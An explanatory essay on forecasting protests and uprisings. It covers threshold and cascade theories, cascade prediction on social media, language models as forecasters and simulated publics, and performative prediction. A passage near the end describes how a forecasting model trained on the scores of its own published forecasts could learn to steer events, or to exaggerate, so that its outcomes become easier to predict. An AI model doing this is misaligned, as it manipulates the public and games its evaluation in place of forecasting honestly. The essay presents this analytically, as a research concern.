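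Lohmann's article was a review of a book by the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp. In a reply, Opp objected that Lohmann's formal model made unrealistic assumptions and used no data, and he argued from surveys that the protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. Lohmann seems to have the stronger case on the surveys. The main one questioned 1,300 Leipzig residents in November and December 1990, a year after the protests had succeeded, and people who know they won can't reliably recall how likely they once thought it was. But Opp is right that a model of ten imaginary people can only show that such outcomes are possible, not that expectations worked this way in Leipzig.

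Even the size of the crowds is in dispute. Most histories put the march of 9 October at 70,000 people. Opp argues in *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹* (The production of historical "facts") that this number is clearly wrong and blames careless handling of data. The cascade theory is hard to test week by week because it depends on how turnout compared with expectations, and historians don't have reliable figures for either.

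### Measuring tension and following growth

Under these theories, the date of onset is the hardest part of an uprising to predict, because the event that tips a tense society may be small and ordinary. Kuran lists what brought crowds into the streets of Petrograd on the first day of the revolution of February 1917. Rumours of a food shortage had produced long queues, a large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, off-duty soldiers were looking for something to do, and women were leaving their factories early to march for Women's Day. The authorities had also sent the capital's usual regiments to the front and replaced them with recruits who fell apart when they met the crowd. A forecaster could have known each of these facts, but would have needed a reason to put them together beforehand. The French sociologist François Chazel, reviewing the debate, likewise finds too much uncertainty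 about whether a mobilisation will emerge.

The level of political tension may be easier to measure, just as foresters can tell how dry a prairie is without knowing who will drop a match. The equivalent of dryness is private opinion, which an anonymous poll can partly reveal. East Germany had such polls. Lohmann notes that the Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig usually questioned more than 1,000 people at a time, in writing and in groups, so that nobody could trace an answer to a person. The samples fell short of Western standards, but they were a far better guide to private opinion than what people said at party meetings.

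Few East Germans knew the results, so the polls could hardly have changed what people expected of each other. Czechoslovakia's government was even stricter. Kuran's 1991 article records that every issue of the government's public opinion bulletin reminded researchers that it was not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances". Governments that keep poll results secret may know more about the tension than outside forecasters, but they too will be misled if people don't trust the promise of anonymity.

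People outside the country noticed some of the change. In the surveys collected in Scheuch's *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, the share of West Germans who thought reunification was certain or probable in the foreseeable future rose from 7 percent in 1983 to 23 percent in 1989. More than three-quarters still did not expect it.

A forecast may also depend on whom the forecaster asks. *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!* (If you go, I'll go too!) uses a computer simulation to study how people form a view of the political mood. In the simulation, societies with less mobile members consistently underestimate the potential for change, and critics of the system gradually come to see more potential for it than contented people do. A forecaster who relied on well-connected supporters of a government would probably hear that all was well. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019)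 also uses simulation, to work out which conditions make the revolutions in Kuran's theory more or less likely, since the theory has to explain why they are so rare.

Once an uprising has started, its growth gives forecasters new evidence every day. In the bell-curve example, a forecaster can tell from the count at round five whether the riot has stalled or is spreading, which no survey of average opinion could have shown at the start. EMBERS also did much better in Brazil once the protests were under way. The forecast can still go wrong if the government makes concessions or opens fire, because either would change the thresholds.

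### Songs, photos and retweets

Nobody can rerun an uprising to see whether it would have turned out differently, but researchers can come close with online cascades. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts and the mathematician Peter Dodds published an experiment known as Music Lab. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds" and showed them how many times people in their own world had downloaded each song.

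Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, and each produced its own hits. The songs that independent visitors liked best rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th among the independent visitors came first in one world and 40th in another. When the site also sorted the songs by number of downloads, which strengthened visitors' influence on each other, the hits became bigger and harder to predict.

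Music Lab provides strong evidence that imitation can turn small early differences into large final ones, because random assignment rules out differences in taste between worlds as the explanation. But downloading a free song carries no risk of arrest, so the experiment is weak evidence about how protesters behave.

It is therefore hard to predict how well a real post will do before anyone has shared it. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict the size of retweet cascades on Twitter from information available in advance. They had an exceptional amount of data about users and content, including how identical content had done before. Even so, their best model had an R² below 0.5, meaning it accounted for less than half of the variation in cascade size. An earlier Twitter study by Bakshy and colleagues had reached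 an R² of about 0.34 and found that the most useful predictor by far was the past success of the person who posted.

Much higher scores are possible once a cascade is under way. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014), Cheng, Adamic and colleagues took 150,572 public photos that people had uploaded to Facebook in June 2013 and that others had shared at least five times. They used the first five shares to predict whether a photo would reach ten, which about half of the photos did. A coin toss would therefore be right 50 percent of the time. The results depended heavily on the kind of information they used:

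| Information used | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything | 79.5% | 0.877 |
| Timing of the early shares and views | 78.0% | 0.870 |
| Who shared it | 73.0% | 0.797 |
| The network through which it spread | 67.1% | 0.735 |
| Who posted it | 63.7% | 0.707 |
| The photo and its caption | 55.8% | 0.582 |

How fast a photo spread predicted its growth almost as well as all the features together, while the photo itself predicted it barely better than chance. Predictions also improved as a cascade grew. It was easier to predict whether a photo with 25 shares would reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten, even though the first meant predicting further ahead. Accuracy was just under 70 percent for posts by ordinary users and over 80 percent for posts by the pages of companies and celebrities. A call to protest that spreads from friend to friend would probably be among the harder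 cases to predict.

Cheng and colleagues also followed separate cascades that began with the same photo. As in Music Lab, these grew to very different sizes. But after seeing a small first part of each, the researchers could predict well which would become the largest. The early events that decide a cascade's size may be unpredictable, but forecasters can soon measure their effects.

*Modeling Morphology of Social Network Cascades* (2013) reports more than 90 percent accuracy on a similar task, using over 8 million tweets. Most cascades are small, so that figure means little without the base rate. The Facebook researchers chose the doubling task to avoid this problem.

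Forecasting whether a cascade will double is much easier than forecasting whether it will become enormous. If half of all cascades double at each step, a photo with five shares has about one chance in 20,000 of reaching 100,000. Because that event is so rare, nearly every alarm for it would be false. The photos in the Facebook sample had a median of ten shares but an average of 61, because the average was pulled up by a few enormous cascades, the ones a government or a newspaper would want to know about.

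Martin and colleagues use the term "peeking" for predicting a post's later success from its early results. A forecast made in advance relies instead on some quality of the post itself. Peeking is useful to anyone who only has to prepare, but much less useful to someone who wants to design a post that will spread, because it doesn't explain why the first people shared it.

### Would better data remove the surprise?

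Some of the error comes from missing information. Cheng and colleagues judged photos by their colours, their general layout and a few categories such as food or landmarks, and judged captions by counting emotional and social words. A current model can recognise the joke in a picture, so predictions from content can probably do better than 55.8 percent. Researchers can also estimate people's thresholds from their past behaviour. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who had records of when each woman in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier estimated the women's thresholds from the order in which they adopted it. He used 18 villages to work out how thresholds depended on the women's circumstances, and then predicted the outcome in the other five.

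When those circumstances explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model did worse than ordinary regression. When they explained just over half, it did far better, and many of its predictions were almost exactly right. This suggests that collecting better data could help forecasters even if they don't learn every threshold. But some of Dozier's variables could not have been measured before the period began, so the model may have had information that a real forecaster would lack, as in the civil war studies that Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined. Riots are also a harder case than family planning, because a person's riot threshold applies to one situation and may be different next month.

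Martin and colleagues wanted to know how much error would be left if the data were perfect. They compare the spread of outcomes among posts of the same quality with the spread among all posts:

1 − R² = variation among posts of equal quality ÷ total variation

"Quality" here means any stable property that makes a post likely to spread, including who posted it. The highest possible R² would be 1 if quality alone decided how well posts did, since posts of equal quality would then do equally well, and 0 if luck decided everything, however good the data.

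One of their arguments for luck is weaker than it looks. The earlier Twitter model predicted individual cascades badly but got the averages right, with an R² of about 0.98 between average predicted and actual sizes. They take this as a sign that at least part of the remaining error is real randomness. But a forecaster who knows only the base rate and repeats it every day also gets the averages right, so a model can do the same while missing a great deal of information.

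Their simulation is better evidence, because the researchers knew everything about it. They let posts spread at random through an artificial network that resembled Twitter. With perfect advance knowledge and posts of nearly equal quality, R² could rise well above anything a real model had achieved. Small errors in estimating quality, or slightly larger differences in quality between posts, lowered it sharply. They conclude that the realistic limit is close to what they achieved on real data. That conclusion depends on how closely the artificial network resembles the real one. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for uprisings, which are far fewer and whose participants have more to hide.

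The simulation also shows why missing information is hard to distinguish from chance. If people acted independently, a small error in the data would have little effect on the forecast, because individual errors would largely cancel out. When people imitate each other, the same error can put the forecast on the wrong side of a tipping point. More data will reduce the error, but the forecaster may need impossibly precise data to avoid being surprised.

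Granovetter's bell curve gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose a perfect survey found that a city's thresholds had an average of 25 and a standard deviation of exactly 12, just short of the tipping point at 12.2. In a random crowd of 100 people from that city, the standard deviation would typically be about 0.8 higher or lower, so some crowds would riot and others would fizzle out. A forecaster could not tell which from the survey. In a random crowd of 100,000, the difference would typically be only about 0.03. This kind of chance therefore matters most while a crowd is small, which is also when a warning would be most useful.

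## Language models as forecasters and as simulated publics

People use language models to forecast unrest in two ways. The direct way is to give a model the latest news and ask how likely a protest is. The other is to simulate a public by having a model play many different people, showing them all the same event, letting them react to one another, and counting how many say they would join in. Direct forecasting has a long public record of scores, though very little of it concerns protest. Researchers have tested simulated publics mostly against surveys and social media posts.

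### From a news search to a probability

Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting, runs simple bots that show how direct forecasting works. Each bot searches the internet for news about a question and passes a summary to a language model. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be yes, and one way it could be no. The bot repeats this five times and submits a combined figure.

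The instructions also include the advice that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most questions, including most about unrest, but the onset of unrest breaks with the status quo. A bot that follows the advice could therefore score well on average and still give a low probability to the few events a user most wants to hear about.

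Stronger systems do more research. The system built by the company Cassi AI splits a question into smaller ones, searches for each, discards old or irrelevant articles and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Longer reasoning seems to help too. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots, with the bots in each pair differing only in how much the model reasoned, and the one that reasoned more won every time. Changing the search provider made no clear difference.

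### Why past events make poor tests

Suppose a researcher asks a current model to imagine that it is 1 July 2024 and estimate the chance that Sheikh Hasina will lose power in Bangladesh by September. The model's training text contains many accounts of her fleeing on 5 August, so a high probability may come from memory. This is the same data leakage as in the civil war studies, but it is harder to remove because nobody can take one fact out of a trained model. Telling the model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't reliably work either, according to research cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026).

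A common remedy is to use only events from after the model's training data ends. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that this can fail because the published end dates are often estimates and later rounds of training can add newer information. According to FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasting bots, a model trained closer to the date of a question also has an advantage, because it knows more about the news of that period and can search more effectively even if it has never seen the answer.

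Live questions, like those in the VIEWS challenge, avoid leakage because the answer doesn't exist yet. But scoring them requires waiting for the outcome, and a better model released next year can't be tested on this year's questions before their answers are known. For rare events the wait is long. If unrest begins in 1 percent of country-months, a live test covering 60 countries for a year would contain about seven onsets, too few to separate a good forecaster from a lucky one.

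### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench is the best-known live test of language models as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs it and issues new questions every two weeks. About half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Software generates the rest, called dataset questions, from regularly updated databases such as ACLED. A typical ACLED question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 percent over the current month's figure by a given date, which can be from a week to ten years ahead.

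In July 2024 Karger and colleagues compared language models with 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a long record of doing well in forecasting contests. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the public 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent to every question would have scored 0.25. Giving the models news articles did not improve their scores. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, a later paper by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that the best model was then GPT-4.5, with a score of 0.101, and that the superforecasters were only modestly ahead.

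In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above them on market questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill than dataset questions, where a machine benefits from looking up many numbers quickly.

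The superforecasters, however, last made forecasts for ForecastBench in July 2024. The AI systems were answering different questions two years later, so the institute adjusted for question difficulty to compare the two groups. It accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems with human forecasts from a single point in time. It adds that superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts, while those in the 2024 exercise worked mostly alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its first point is right, and the institute had largely conceded it. The second is overstated, because about halfway through the nine-day exercise the organisers let the superforecasters see and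 discuss one another's forecasts. Good Judgment's earlier *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raises a problem that a new round of human forecasts won't fully solve. The developers now know what kinds of dataset question to expect and can train their systems for them, whereas in 2024 the superforecasters saw those questions for the first time.

A different objection is that each market question comes with the market's current price, which is itself a crowd's forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether 527 entries had improved on the price they were given. 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. This means that the machines and the superforecasters both started from a good forecast and added at most a little. It doesn't mean that the machines cheated,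 since the superforecasters had seen the prices too.

This matters for unrest because hardly anyone runs a prediction market on a strike in a provincial town. Dominus also looked at models that ForecastBench's organisers had run with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These were plain models, many of them old, without the research tools of a system like Cassi's. Still, a good score on market questions is weak evidence that a model can forecast a protest for which no crowd forecast exists.

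### Professionals against bots

Metaculus avoids relying on an outdated human baseline by asking professionals and bots the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, ten professionals answered 99 of these shared questions. They had three days for each question and could talk to each other. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. The bot team consisted of the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions.

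For a yes-or-no question, the score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to whatever actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 50 percent probability and the bots gave it 41 percent, the score is about −20. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score for each season. The last column converts each average into how much less probability the bots typically gave the actual outcome than the professionals did.

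| Season | Bot team's average score | Typical shortfall in probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring. Choosing the bots carefully also mattered, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals.

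In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls arguing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close. De Neufville has been working with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots. On 20 August 2026, a bot led the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and bots held half of the top ten places.

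### No separate score for unrest

None of these results measures how well models forecast unrest specifically, and nobody appears to have published a score for protest questions alone. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes separate results for market and dataset questions, and Metaculus for yes-or-no, numerical and multiple-choice questions. In the Metaculus contests, any questions about demonstrations would be mixed in with others about Tesla's deliveries or the price of petrol.

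ForecastBench releases its questions, forecasts and outcomes, so someone could work out part of the answer from them. ACLED supplied 3,220 of the 6,435 questions in the original bank, but the organisers draw equally from nine sources, so ACLED's share of the questions that forecasters answered was closer to a ninth. That would still be a large sample after two years, and analysing it separately would be the easiest useful research to do in this field.

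The result would need careful reading, because a question about a 10 percent rise mostly tests whether a forecaster understands how counts vary. If protests in a country happen independently at a steady average of 20 a month, the count will reach 22 or more in about 36 percent of months by chance. A model that accounts for this variation can score quite well without any information about the country's politics. ForecastBench also checks forecasts against the latest version of each database, so a change in ACLED's sources can change the correct answer from no to yes.

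### Twenty-two conflict zones

Language models did much worse in the most detailed test on political violence than in the tournaments. In the July 2026 study of how unevenly the press covers conflicts, Nemkova also had two models forecast whether deaths in each of 22 countries over 30 days would exceed the recent level by more than 30 percent. Deaths rose that much in 132 of the 660 test cases, or 20 percent. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall.

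| Forecaster | What it received | F1 |
|---|---|---:|
| An alarm every time | Nothing | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | Eleven measures of recent violence | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Country and dates | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | Country and dates | 0.333 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Country, dates and three monthly event counts | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o | Country, dates and three monthly event counts | 0.168 |

GPT-4o did no better than always predicting a rise. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into violent and peaceful ones instead of forecasting changes. In 13 of the 22 countries, Llama's precision and recall are exactly what it would have got by predicting a rise every month. Llama predicted a rise in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least press coverage for their level of violence, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no rises in the 120 cases from Belarus,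 Iran, Israel and Poland, and missed the five that occurred.

The main comparison was unfair, though, because the language models received only a country's name and some dates, while the logistic regression had detailed figures on recent deaths, including whether they had risen in the past two weeks. Without trend data, the language models could do little more than sort countries, unless they had memorized what happened.

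The last two rows of the table therefore show the more damaging result. When Nemkova also gave the models the number of violent events in each of the three preceding months, both got worse. In the least-covered countries, 18.6 percent of GPT-4o's alarms were right. Deaths rose in 25.2 percent of cases there, so random alarms would have been right more often. Even in this test, the models had less information than the regression, because their counts were older and covered events, while the question was about deaths.

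Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, gave the same two models much fuller evidence, including economic figures and the predictions of conventional machine-learning models. On 310 cases from five countries, Llama's F1 was 0.278. Asking it to reflect on its answer raised this only to about 0.30. Having it diagnose why it was uncertain and then take a step matched to the diagnosis, such as comparing its sources one by one if they conflicted, raised F1 to 0.379. But deaths rose in 21 percent of these cases, so predicting a rise every time would have scored about 0.35, well within the margin of error of the best result.

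Both models date from 2024 and belong to the generation that clearly lost to professional forecasters. Nemkova did not test the newer models that reason at length before answering. The results are a good reason not to ask an old chatbot whether violence will rise in Somalia next month, but they are weak evidence of what the best systems of late 2026 can do. Like the VIEWS challenge, the study covers deaths in armed conflict, not protests.

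### A war that the models had not read about

Li and colleagues tested newer models on the war between Iran, Israel and the United States that broke out at the end of February 2026, after the models' training had ended. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, such as Qatar's halt to energy production and the choice of a new supreme leader in Iran. For each moment, they gave the models only news published up to that point. They asked 42 questions that later events would settle, along with five open-ended ones.

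They report that the models often reasoned well about strategy. The models considered what each side stood to gain and what it could supply, not just its official statements, and some predicted escalation before the fighting began. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics, where several actors were sending ambiguous signals. At first the models tended to predict rapid containment, but they shifted towards predicting a longer war of attrition as the news came in.

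The study shows how models reason in a crisis more than it measures their accuracy, and Li and colleagues say they did not intend it as a forecasting benchmark. It covers little more than a week of one war. They also chose the 11 moments after seeing which ones had mattered, partly by asking five people in the region what they remembered most vividly. A forecaster living through a crisis doesn't know which moments will matter. The models' weakness in politics is a concern for forecasting unrest, because an uprising depends on what protesters, police and ministers each expect the others to do.

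Judging by the study and the tournament results together, current models would likely do much better than GPT-4o did on the 22 conflict zones. A fair test would be to give a current system the same recent figures as the logistic regression and compare their forecasts for future months.

### Questions with an "if" in them

A user may want to know how likely protests are next month if the government cancels a fare rise, and how likely they are if it doesn't. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions of this kind about a year earlier, and that the models of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander interviewed expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

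A correct conditional forecast may still not show what effect a government's choice would have. Governments are more likely to cancel a fare rise when they already fear a revolt. Protests might therefore be more common after cancellations than after fare rises that go ahead, even if cancelling calms people down. To isolate the effect of cancelling, a forecaster has to compare cases that were equally tense beforehand.

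Such forecasts are hard to score because only one of the two futures happens. The institute's researchers plan to use Freeciv, a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again. That should show whether models can tell cause from coincidence in a game, though a game has no hidden grievances or frightened police officers. Simulated publics are appealing for a similar reason, because people can run a simulation once with the fare rise and once without it.

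### How a simulated public works

The modeller first writes a profile for each simulated person, or agent, perhaps giving age, job, politics and friends. A language model then receives one profile at a time, along with some news, and responds as that person. The response may be a new post, a repost of someone else's or an answer about whether the person would go to a march. The program shows each response to that agent's friends and repeats the process for several rounds. Li and colleagues cite one system of this kind, MiroFish, which builds an artificial society from real data and runs it forward to forecast events.

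A crowd simulated with language-model agents is close to Granovetter's model of a riot, except that the modeller doesn't have to set each agent's threshold for joining. Instead, the language model generates each agent's willingness to join from its profile and what the others are doing. If the modeller runs the simulation 1,000 times and a large protest forms in 300 of them, the forecast is 30 percent. That is the rate of protests in the simulation, and it is a good estimate for the real city only if the agents differ from one another, and influence one another, much as the residents do.

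### Tests against real people

In the best-known test of simulated individuals, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives. They gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered a long social survey as that person. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always give the same answer. The simulated people, called agents, matched the participants' answers about 69 percent of the time. The participants matched their own earlier answers about 81 percent of the time, so the agents were about 85 percent as accurate as the participants themselves. Agents given only a person's basic demographic details were about 71 percent as accurate as the participants.

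The agents were less accurate in economic games, where participants decided how much money to share with or entrust to someone else. Joining a protest also involves sacrifice or risk, so this is probably the more relevant result. Each agent also answered alone, so the experiment didn't test whether simulated people influence one another as real people do, and that influence determines whether a crowd grows.

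Language models have also been tested on predicting the average effect of a message on a large group. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments, with more than 105,000 American participants, in which different groups read different texts and then answered the same questions. GPT-4 simulated the answers of a representative sample of Americans, and the effects it predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was 0.90 for studies still unpublished when the model's training ended, so leakage doesn't explain the result. This is impressive for predicting which of several texts will change survey answers the most, but it doesn't show whether the model can predict if anyone would join a protest.

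### Too little variety

Simulated groups tend to give averages close to those of real people, but their answers vary less. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found this pattern when they gave ChatGPT the profiles of people who had answered a large American election survey and asked it how warmly each person felt towards 11 social and political groups. Small changes in the prompt's wording altered the results, as did repeating the same prompt three months later.

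Too little variation among simulated people may be tolerable in an opinion poll, but it can reverse the forecast for a crowd. In Granovetter's bell-curve example, nearly everyone would riot if the thresholds had a standard deviation of 15. A simulated crowd with the right average but 20 percent less spread would have a standard deviation of 12, just below the tipping point. Its riot would stall at about four people because the simulation leaves out the unusually bold people who go first.

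Detailed interviews should restore some of the variety, and Park and colleagues found that accuracy differed less between racial and political groups when agents had interviews to draw on. But adding more agents won't fix the problem, because if one language model plays a million people, its mistakes will tend to run in the same direction and won't cancel out as the errors of a million separate respondents might.

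Simulated agents may also imitate each other too much. In *OASIS* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues built a simulated social network that can hold up to a million agents and repeated a well-known experiment on how early votes affect later opinions of a comment. Their agents went along with others' opinions more readily than people had. Too much imitation could make a simulated protest grow too fast, while too little variety among agents could make it die out. A modeller who doesn't know the size of either error can't tell whether the forecast is too high or too low.

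A language model learns mostly from what people have written, often in public. In a country where people hide their opinions out of fear of the state, that text contains the opinions they pretended to have. For example, a simulated East German of 1988, built from newspapers and records of party meetings, would probably have expressed loyalty to the state.

### Simulated movements and real unrest

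Mou, Wei and Huang (2024) studied something closer to collective action in *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change*. They simulated how Twitter users responded to events connected with three movements: MeToo, Black Lives Matter and the protests over the end of the constitutional right to abortion in the United States. Language models played the most influential users, and simple mathematical rules governed the many ordinary ones, so the simulation needed much less computation. When the researchers compared the simulated opinions and posts with the real ones, this mixture worked better than rules alone.

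All three movements were already famous when the language models were trained, so a model playing an activist may have been drawing on accounts of what activists did. The researchers also studied opinion on Twitter, not turnout in the street. They started from events they knew had set off a large response, but a forecaster can't know in advance which events will.

A convincing test on real unrest would also have to include places and weeks without any. A team could build simulated populations for 50 towns, publish a probability of protest for each town every week for a year, and compare its Brier score with the scores from forecasting the base rate and from assuming that next week will be like this one. No published study appears to have done this. Until one does, a simulated public is best used to suggest how a protest might spread, and there is no good reason to trust the probabilities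 it produces.

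## When a forecast changes the event

Unlike a weather forecast, a published forecast of a protest can change the event it predicts. If a newspaper predicts a huge march on Saturday, some readers will go because they feel safer in a big crowd. Others will stay at home because it seems likely to be large without them, and the police may close the square. Any of these reactions can make the forecast more or less accurate than if nobody had read it.

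### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false belief can lead people to act in ways that make it true. His best-known example is a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. A forecast is self-defeating when people's response to it makes it false. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's review *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives an example in which a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear and drivers then switch to that road and fill it.

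The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions made economic forecasting impossible, because any authoritative forecast would change the activity it described. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a study of election forecasts, showed that this was too pessimistic, because a forecaster can allow for people's reactions in advance.

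Suppose that the share of a union's members who join a march depends on the forecast they read:

turnout = 0.6 − 0.5 × forecast

These members are less likely to go if they expect many others to go. If the forecaster announces a turnout of 60 percent, only 30 percent turn up. If the forecaster announces 40 percent, turnout is 0.6 − 0.2, or 40 percent, so the forecast comes true even though everyone has read it and reacted.

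If turnout responds continuously to the forecast, without jumps, at least one forecast will still be correct after people react to it. Turnout can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100 percent. So as the forecast rises from 0 to 100 percent, turnout starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it, and the two must be equal at some point.

The forecaster can't use this argument to find the correct forecast. One method to try is announcing each march's turnout as the forecast for the next. After a first forecast of 60 percent, the union's turnout would be 30, 45, 37.5 and then about 41 percent, approaching 40. But if members reacted three times as strongly, so that turnout was 1 − 1.5 × forecast, 40 percent would still be correct and the method would fail. After a first forecast of 50 percent, turnout would be 25, 62.5, about 6 and then about 91 percent, moving further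 from 40 each time.

If turnout jumps when the forecast crosses some level, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose half the members would march, but the police ban any march with a forecast turnout of 30 percent or more. Any forecast below 30 percent is then too low, and any other forecast leads to a ban, so nobody marches. A large crowd of varied people probably reacts fairly smoothly to a forecast, but an official who follows a rule like this one causes a jump. Jordan (1980) found another limit in *On the predictability of economic events*. In a model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

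### When two different forecasts would both come true

Now suppose members imitate each other. If the forecast is below 30 percent, only the committed 10 percent march. If it is 30 percent or more, 70 percent march. This is like the threshold model of riots, except that people respond to a published number instead of a visible crowd.

Forecasts of 10 percent and 70 percent turnout would both come true, so whoever publishes the forecast chooses the outcome. An organiser would announce 70 percent and a worried minister 10 percent, and either could later point out that the forecast was correct. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer one to the other. An inaccurate forecast would also have a large effect, since announcing 35 percent would bring out 70 percent.

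In the example, the publisher has this power because every member reads the forecast, believes it and has no other guide to what people will do. Real union members can ask their friends, and a rival forecaster can publish a different number.

### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers took up the problem much later. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In one of the paper's examples, police patrol an area where crime is forecast, which may deter the crime.

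Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is still the best fit to the data produced when people act on its predictions. In the first union example 40 percent is stable, and in the imitation example both 10 and 70 percent are. Developers usually retrain a model on the latest results when the data change, much as the union's forecaster did by announcing the last turnout as the next forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, retraining leads to a stable model if people's behaviour doesn't change too much when the model changes. For a single number scored by its squared error, this means turnout must move by less than one point for each point the forecast moves. The union's forecaster succeeded when turnout moved by half a point for each point of the forecast, and failed when turnout moved by one and a half.

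A stable forecast is not always the one with the best score. The researchers show this with a biased coin, but towns will do as well. Suppose protests occur in 70 percent of restless towns and 30 percent of quiet ones when the forecast for every town is 50 percent. Each point that a forecast moves away from 50 then moves the real probability by a fifth of a point in the same direction. The results for two possible forecasts are:

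| Forecast (restless / quiet towns) | Real probability | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|
| 75% / 25% | 75% / 25% | 0.188 |
| 83% / 17% | 77% / 23% | 0.183 |

The honest forecast in the first row matches what happens, but the exaggerated forecast in the second has the better (lower) Brier score. Although exaggerating makes the stated probabilities slightly wrong, it also pushes each town closer to certain protest or certain calm, which makes the outcome easier to forecast.

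Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say a forecaster can score well by learning, which means describing the world better, or by steering, which means moving the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. In the imitation example, a forecast of 70 percent is 60 points too high while turnout stands at 10 percent. Publishing it raises turnout to 70 percent, so the forecaster gets the same accuracy score as one who had discovered a movement that was already growing.

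*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges for language models trained to forecast. Training could reward a model for steering events if the model learns from the scores of its own published forecasts, but not if it learns from old questions or from forecasts nobody saw.

### Does expecting a crowd make people join it?

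The best test of how expectations affect protest comes from Hong Kong, where opponents of the government marched every 1 July. For *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues recruited students at one university a week before the 2016 march. They asked the students whether they planned to go and paid them for accurate guesses about how many others in the study planned to. About 17 percent said they planned to march or thought they were more likely than not to.

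The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this true figure. Students who had guessed too low now expected more of the others to march, and those who had guessed too high expected fewer. Two weeks after the march, the researchers asked all the students whether they had gone. The results cover 1,234 students, and the counts were calculated from the published percentages.

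| Student's first guess | Effect on expected turnout | Marched, if not told | Marched, if told |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 17% | +4.5 points | 3.5% (10 of 288) | 1.4% (8 of 585) |
| Above 17% | −9.5 points | 0.9% (1 of 113) | 7.3% (18 of 248) |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more of the others planned to, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. A student's own chance of marching fell by a little under half a point for each point that expected turnout rose, which is close to the slope in the invented union example.

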